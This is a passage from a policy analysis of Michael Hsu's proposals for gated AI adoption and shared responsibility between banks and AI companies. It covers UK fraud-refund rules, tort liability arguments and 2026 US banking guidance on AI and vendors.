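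CoSAI makes the developer responsible for the model's built-in guardrails in all three arrangements. But the project is about security and excludes hallucinations. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that misreads a correct fee schedule, although this is the kind of failure Hsu thought he had found at Air Canada.

The framework also adds to Hsu's three phases of AI use by shifting accountability as the AI acts more independently. The user or the deploying organization is mainly accountable while a person starts each action. Accountability moves to the application's developer once the AI carries out plans that people approve or supervise. When the AI works largely alone, the company that provides the agent shares accountability with the developer, while the deploying organization still sets the limits. A bank that passed Hsu's last gate would thus share responsibility with these companies,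 at least on paper, but its supervisors would still hold it to account.

Other published schemes also assign duties by role. Microsoft divides AI security duties according to whether the customer brings its own model, uses the company's AI platform or buys its finished Copilot product. The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry group, issued separate guidance in June 2026 for model providers and application providers, covering 18 areas of control. Under ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, platforms should pass the model provider's obligations on to their own customers. This shifts responsibility from the AI company to the user, whereas Hsu wanted AI companies to take on more of it.

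### Contracts and lawsuits

Hsu accepted that contracts and lawsuits could in theory solve the problem. A bank could negotiate for its AI supplier to share the cost of failures, or sue it for negligence or for selling a defective product. He doubted that such steps would have much broader effect, but he supported this only by referring generally to the history of networks, platforms and utilities and citing a textbook by Morgan Ricks and others.

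His doubt is most defensible for individual customers. Moffatt's damages would hardly have paid for an expert to examine a language model. Customers also usually have no contract with the model's developer, and lawyers told National Magazine that Canadian courts had not yet decided whether a developer owes them a duty of care. If the company using the AI brought the developer into the case, the developer could blame how the company had trained the system. A large bank with thousands of refunds to recover is in a stronger position and can demand better terms before it signs a contract, but most of the banks Hsu supervised were small.

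In a footnote, Hsu cited a January 2024 paper by the law professor Gabriel Weil, who puts much more faith in tort law, the law of compensation for harm. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts with the problem that no court could make a developer pay for a catastrophe, because the damages would exceed what the company owned or could insure. Weil therefore wants developers to face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were careful. He also wants courts to add punitive damages in cases of smaller harm where the same conduct risked a catastrophe. Developers would then have a reason to take precautions, and regulators would not need to know which precautions work best.

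Weil's and Hsu's views are compatible up to a point, since Weil describes tort law as he would like it to become and Hsu doubted that lawsuits alone would be enough. They differ on who should choose the precautions. Weil would leave that mainly to developers, under threat of liability, while Hsu would have industry and government write the duties down. Weil's approach suits rare and enormous harms better than a $20 fee error, where proving the cause would cost far more than $20.

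A written framework would still need contracts or regulation behind it. CoSAI sets no penalties and leaves liability to regulation, contracts and governance policy.

### Who would write and enforce the rules?

Hsu suggested that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body then only months old, could develop the framework with its consortium of more than 280 organizations. He recalled that a consortium had developed the internet's protocols in the 1980s. That comparison makes the job look too easy, because everyone benefits when computers use the same protocol, but someone else has to bear any cost that a framework removes from a bank.

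For enforcement, Hsu mentioned self-regulatory organizations such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokerage firms generally have to join and which can fine or expel them. He also mentioned payment networks such as Nacha and The Clearing House, whose members accept common rules to use the network. Both kinds of organization control access to something their members need. An AI company can sell models to banks without joining such an organization, so Congress would have to require membership, or banks would have to agree to buy only from members. Hsu saw a role for the Financial Stability Oversight Council in coordinating agencies and making recommendations to Congress.

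Hsu's remaining option was Britain's way of splitting the cost of authorized push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the payment. This fits his remark near the beginning of the speech that a shared responsibility model for fraud, scams and ransomware might be a useful place to start. Yet his main example was an error by a company's own chatbot. American Banker's *Hsu says banks and AI companies should share responsibility for model errors* (2024) presented the plan as being about errors, while lawyers at Freshfields described it as a framework for fraud, scams and ransomware (Hashmall, Sewell and colleagues, in *Treasury and FSOC Sharpen Focus on Risks of AI in the Financial Sector*).

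A cloud-style division of duties can build on the contract between a bank and its chatbot vendor. It is little help when a criminal uses another company's software to clone a customer's voice, because the bank has no contract with that company. Some rule for sharing losses between unconnected parties would be needed instead.

### How Britain splits fraud losses

Hsu spoke of the British split as existing practice, but it became mandatory on October 7, 2024, four months after his speech. Before that, many banks followed a voluntary code under which the bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. The current rules, as Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) sets them out, work like this:

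- The victim's bank refunds the money within five business days. It can pause the clock to gather information, but must close the claim within 35 business days.
- It then collects half from the bank that held the receiving account, so each pays £5,000 on a £10,000 scam.
- The duty to refund stops at £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100.
- The bank can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, for example in ignoring a clear warning, unless they were vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves.
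- International payments and payments to crypto exchanges are not covered.

The limit was originally going to be £415,000, but the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Pay.UK, which operates the payment network, monitors compliance and shares its data with the regulator (*APPR policy continues to deliver positive outcomes* (2025)). The scheme thus combines two of the options on Hsu's list, split liability and a role for a payment network.

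According to the latest official figures (PSR, 2026), victims got back £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in reimbursable claims. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. Frontier Economics, which also counted losses outside the rules, found that the share reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%.

The scheme also seems to have reduced fraud. Frontier Economics estimated that losses in the first year were about 21% below their 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year, while payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. The largest falls were at firms that had previously had the most fraud. But the rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and some criminals may have moved to payments the rules don't cover. If the scheme caused all of the growth in international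 scams, and also reduced scams that victims have not yet reported, its net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year.

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, disputes this improvement. It reported that this type of fraud rose 19% in 2025 (UK Finance, 2026). It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and includes business and international payments. Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of payment, which better shows what changed after October 2024 but misses slow frauds that victims have yet to discover.

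Despite these doubts, the scheme is better evidence for Hsu's principle than either of his own examples. The bank that holds a fraudster's account is well placed to notice and close it, but used to have little financial reason to do so. Once these banks became liable for half the loss, they strengthened their controls, and firms told Frontier Economics that the new liability was an important reason.

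A fixed split also avoids the argument over fault that makes model errors difficult. A bank and a model developer could each pay half whenever a chatbot misstated a fee, without working out why. But the developer would pay half even when the bank had forgotten to update its documents, and the bank would have less reason to keep them current. Collecting the money might also be a problem. Only 67% of receiving firms paid their share within the five-day limit between October 2024 and June 2025, according to the PSR's *Practical insights for consumers and firms*.

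More importantly for Hsu's proposal, only banks and other payment firms share the cost in Britain. Telecoms companies, AI companies and online platforms, where 69% of these scams begin, do not contribute. UK Finance objects on much the same grounds as Hsu, arguing that the sectors where most scams start should take much greater responsibility. The PSR has also called for more from technology and telecoms firms, though its plans for them so far are about gathering and reporting information. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) promises a report in December 2026 on the platforms that fraudsters use most and a consultation on collecting such data every year, but it does not propose that the platforms pay.

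## How did others respond, and what happened to his proposals?

Lawyers who advise financial firms wrote most of the published replies that address Hsu by name. The replies dealt more with his caution than with his plan for AI companies to share responsibility. None came from bankers, AI companies or legislators, so it is hard to tell how much support the plan had.

### Replies to the two speeches

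Steven Lofchie, a financial regulation lawyer, gave the harshest reply to the 2023 speech in *Acting Comptroller Hsu Calls for "Responsible" Approach to Tokenization/AI Innovation*. He thought Hsu's approach "would kill innovation". He argued that telling firms to innovate responsibly means little unless they can take real actions to do so. He also argued that if regulators prohibit AI until its creators understand why it reaches its conclusions, nobody will find it worthwhile to work on the problem.

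The second argument mostly fails because Hsu wanted banks to start small and expand, which gives developers a reason to keep working. It would hold if a gate required something nobody could deliver, such as a full explanation of every decision, because that would amount to a ban. Lofchie's first argument is stronger, since in 2023 Hsu told banks to expand only when ready but gave them no way to judge readiness. The gates he proposed a year later were more concrete, though he still left each bank to set the conditions for opening them.

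Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, counted five uses of the word "brakes" in the 2023 speech and described its tone as one of "concern and skepticism". Its practical complaint was that banks trying new technology to catch money launderers may worry that examiners will punish them for the system's mistakes. They may also worry about having to answer for suspicious payments that the old system missed and a better one exposes.

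The blog's example was a Google Cloud product launched five days after Hsu spoke. HSBC, a customer, reported at least twice as many true hits from over 60% fewer alerts, so each alert was at least five times as likely to be worth investigating. These figures come from the vendor's press release, but if they are even roughly right, a bank that pauses at a gate is left using a weaker system. Hsu's advice to talk to regulators early would help such a bank only if the regulators also promised some leniency about what the new system turned up.

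Hashmall and colleagues, lawyers at Freshfields, thought Hsu's 2024 speech went beyond the analytic framework the FSOC published in November 2023. That framework helps the council identify vulnerabilities, such as opaque models and many firms' reliance on the same data. Hsu discussed who should be accountable for failures. The lawyers described his proposal and the open questions about enforcing it, but didn't say whether they agreed with it.

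They also compared his gates with keeping a human in the loop. The two are related, but having a person approve each decision is a control within a phase. At the gate before the agent phase, a bank decides whether to stop requiring that approval.

Other responses were brief. The Treasury Department's *FSOC and the Brookings Institution Host a Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recorded Hsu's call for shared responsibility without endorsing it. In August, Naimon and Stapleton (2024) opened *3 Ways To Limit Risks Of Black-Box AI In Financial Services* with his remarks on AI as a black box and what that means for accountability.

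### Other views at the 2024 conference

Several other speakers at the conference also discussed regulation, though not in response to Hsu. According to Brookings, Terah Lyons, JPMorgan Chase's head of AI policy, wanted regulators to clarify how firms should implement AI responsibly. Lisa Rice, who leads the National Fair Housing Alliance, wanted substantial testing before a system's release, with a team of trusted institutions attacking the models to look for bias and other harm. Hilary Allen thought the stakes might be so high in some places that regulators need rules to "just say no".

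Rice's proposal would help when many banks buy the same model, a problem Hsu's gates do not address. One team could test the model before release and find faults that would affect all of the banks. But it could not test each bank's own instructions, documents and staff, so banks would still need their own gates. Allen's rule would permanently forbid some uses instead of gating them. It would avoid the competitive pressure Hsu feared, because no bank could gain by going first, but regulators would have to know in advance which uses to forbid.

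Some speakers focused more on the regulators' own abilities. Erie Meyer of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said agencies needed the right talent to understand how firms work and where the risks are. Jo Ann Barefoot, who runs the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, suggested using AI in fair-lending examinations. Yellen proposed scenario analysis, in which regulators and firms work through possible future failures to find their weaknesses. Hsu's bank-run scenario would be an obvious one to analyze this way.

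### Treasury, the AI Safety Institute and the FSOC

Treasury issued a request for comment on AI in finance during the conference, so it was not responding to Hsu's speech. Hashmall and colleagues counted 19 multi-part questions about how firms use AI, its opportunities and risks, and what else Treasury might do. The risks Treasury named included bias, concentration, herding and hallucinations. Commenters had until August 12, 2024, and could have used the last group of questions to argue that AI companies should share losses.

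Treasury's report followed in December 2024, a month before the administration changed. It recommended more cooperation among regulators, further study of gaps in the rules, and clearer supervisory expectations. It also recommended that firms review whether their AI complied with existing law. None of these recommendations would shift any costs from banks to AI companies.

Hsu had suggested that the US AI Safety Institute draft the shared responsibility framework with its consortium. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new remit centered on voluntary standards and agreements with AI companies, and on testing models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This work has little to do with deciding whether a bank or its vendor refunds a customer. The detailed division of duties that appeared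 in 2026 came instead from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI.

The FSOC first identified AI as a potential vulnerability in its 2023 annual report, six months before Hsu's speech. Under Bessent, its emphasis shifted towards growth. In December 2025, he announced a working group to study how AI could make the financial system more resilient and what risks AI poses. The group could do some of the coordinating that Hsu wanted from the council, but it has no power to make AI companies pay for anything. That would take legislation or contracts.

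### Hood and Gould

Rodney Hood, who followed Hsu as Acting Comptroller, spoke in April 2025 at a symposium held by Rice's organization. In that speech, *AI in Financial Services*, Hood (2025) described the risks of AI much as Hsu had, saying that it can be hard to explain and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination by finding relationships that people cannot see. He called for "effective, but not burdensome" oversight based on existing guidance. He did not mention gates between phases or a shared responsibility model.

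Hood was most interested in bringing more people into the banking system. He said AI could improve credit models by using other data, such as rent payments and cash flow, provided banks built and used it responsibly. Hsu had seen the same benefit in his credit card example but focused on the risks to fairness.

Jonathan Gould became Comptroller in July 2025, and his position is clearest from what the OCC has issued since. Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) quotes an OCC statement that the agency supports banks' efforts to integrate AI into their core functions while managing the risk. That statement is consistent with Hood's views. The practical difference is that Hood told banks to manage AI in line with conventional model risk management, and in 2026 the OCC withdrew the guidance that had defined it.

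### The April 2026 guidance

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 model risk guidance with *Model Risk Management: Revised Guidance*. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC presented it as part of a wider effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

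The size threshold alone excludes most banks, since only 54 of those the OCC supervised in late 2024 had even $10 billion in assets. The guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

Hsu had wanted controls to get stronger from one phase to the next, but excluding generative and agentic AI from the guidance could leave a later phase with less coverage than an earlier one. In the card-dispute example, the guidance could cover a statistical model that estimates the chance of fraud while a clerk still makes every decision, but it would not cover the AI agent that later rules on claims and moves the money.

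The agencies had a sensible reason for the exclusion. Guidance written for models that turn data into estimates fits a chatbot badly, and detailed advice on agents might be out of date within a year. But banks still had a duty to operate safely, as Stanley (2026) pointed out in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, and the exclusion left them without an agreed account of how to do so. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers would have to sort out many concerns for themselves. It cited a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. That growth was probably from a very low base, since few people used generative AI in 2021.

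The agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, lists no such request, although the agencies could have published one elsewhere.

### Gates in the examiners' framework

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, written for its own examiners. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. The OCC took the term from a recent executive order, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm also says the agency used AI to help prepare the document, which is close to what Barefoot had wanted from regulators.

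The framework has six parts: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Several of its ideas resemble Hsu's.

| | Hsu's gates, June 2024 | OCC framework, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a use riskier | A move from input to co-pilot to agent, contact with customers, a role in critical operations | The consequences of failure, how much agency the bank hands over, how closely people oversee it |
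| When a bank checks | Before each new phase | Before deployment, after material changes and at "lifecycle gates" |
| Who answers for the system | The bank settles this before it opens the gate | The bank may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use |
| Force | A speech with no penalties | A resource for examiners that sets no new requirements for banks |

The OCC's approach improves on Hsu's in one respect. Hsu's phases are based on how independently the AI acts, which is only part of the risk, while the OCC starts from the consequences. A model that only advises on large loans can do much more harm than an agent that books meeting rooms on its own. In an example reported by Schroeder (2026) in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, a simple agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model for internal use.

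The framework also separates two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" approves an output before the bank uses it, like the clerk in the co-pilot phase of the card-dispute example. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and must have the authority and practical ability to step in. A clerk watching thousands of automatic refunds a day, for example, may have the authority to stop one but no realistic chance of noticing that it is wrong. Monitoring may also cover rare events that could cause serious harm, which an average error rate can hide.

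The resemblance shows that an agency with a much lighter approach to regulation found similar controls useful, but not that Hsu influenced the framework. Banks already approved new products in stages under the OCC's 2017 guidance, and checking a system before giving it more power is a fairly obvious idea.

It is uncertain how much difference the framework will make. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, or examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Schroeder notes, however, that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. A bank that knows which questions its examiner may ask has good reason to prepare answers, but it can still set and move its own gates.

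### Banks still answer for their vendors

Hsu's proposal for shared responsibility fared worse than his proposal for gates. On September 11, 2026, the three banking agencies and the credit union regulator proposed replacing the 2023 guidance on third-party risk. Banks would remain liable for what their vendors do in regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Hsu thought this arrangement was inadequate for AI.

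Banks agree with part of his diagnosis. In May 2026, four trade groups published the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* after a roundtable with banks, technology companies and current and former regulators. They reported that banks often lack the bargaining power to get information, audit rights or contractual protection from dominant cloud and AI providers. Anthropic took part in the roundtable, but the organizers kept comments anonymous and warned that participation did not imply endorsement, so the report does not show what any AI company thinks of sharing responsibility.

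Hsu wanted the vendor's duties to grow where the bank's control ends, but the trade groups mainly want examiners to stop criticizing banks for failing to obtain information that vendors do not make available. This is fair to a small bank that has asked and been refused. But if the bank need not have the information and the vendor need not provide it, nobody outside the vendor might know about a fault until customers are harmed. The trade groups moved somewhat toward Hsu's position by supporting industry standards and certification for vendors. They also listed the Bank Service Company Act, which lets federal regulators examine some of the firms that serve banks, as a possible longer-term tool for holding vendors accountable.

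They also warned the agencies against cutting detail from the 2023 guidance, because banks use it as leverage with vendors. A bank that wants a vendor's security records can point to the guidance and say that its regulator expects it to ask. One participant cited the exclusion of generative and agentic AI from the April guidance as the kind of change that could do damage. Four months later, the agencies proposed to omit the lists of factors that banks should consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring vendors.

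If a bank asks the vendor of its customer chatbot for test results and advance notice of model changes, it can cite the regulators' list in the 2023 guidance. Under the proposal, the vendor could reply that no such list exists, and the bank could sign anyway if it judged that other factors made up for the missing information. If the vendor then changed the model and the chatbot quoted the wrong fees, the bank would still be responsible. The lost leverage would probably matter most with smaller vendors that want the bank's business, since the biggest providers can already refuse.

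The agencies argue that the 2023 guidance was overly detailed and discouraged banks from working with newer firms. Less paperwork on low-risk vendors would leave banks more time for riskier ones. In the proposal, the agencies also recognize that banks might manage these risks together, through a consortium or a standard-setting organization. Hsu had mentioned similar bodies, but Morrison Foerster traces the idea to Travis Hill, who suggested a standard-setting organization for financial technology companies in 2023, while on the FDIC's board. Banks that jointly refused to buy models from vendors without certain safeguards would have more bargaining power than any one bank alone. The agencies have extended the comment deadline to December 16, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

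### A lighter touch or more oversight?

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for lighter oversight. In a speech in early 2026, quoted by Tandem, she called innovation a necessary part of financial services and said supervisory guidance should not be a barrier to it. In July she argued that low-risk uses of AI deserve less regulatory attention, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026), and said she was working with regulators abroad to emphasize innovation.

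This is compatible with much of what Hsu said. He also thought controls should depend on how a bank uses AI, and it would be wasteful to examine a tool that summarizes meetings as closely as one that approves loans. But uses change. A bank may introduce an AI system to summarize customer complaints, then let it recommend refunds, then let it pay them. If examiners classify the system only at the start, it could keep receiving lighter scrutiny long after it has stopped being low-risk. Reassessing it after each material change, as the OCC's framework suggests, would prevent this if banks recognized such changes and reported them honestly.

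In September 2026, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called for more oversight in October. The OCC's November framework has since weakened the complaint that federal supervisors ignore AI agents, but it does not create binding duties, which would require Congress or a formal rule. Harker (2026), however, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

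State examiners acted on AI without waiting for Congress. In September 2026, their umbrella group published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The playbook covers generative AI, which the federal agencies had left out of their April guidance (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By November, states were making AI part of routine examinations and telling firms what to document about their use of it (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026).

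State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, but most of these are small, and the banks the OCC supervises hold most of the assets. The states' greater advantage is that they also supervise nonbank financial companies, including fintech rivals that gates at national banks would not apply to.
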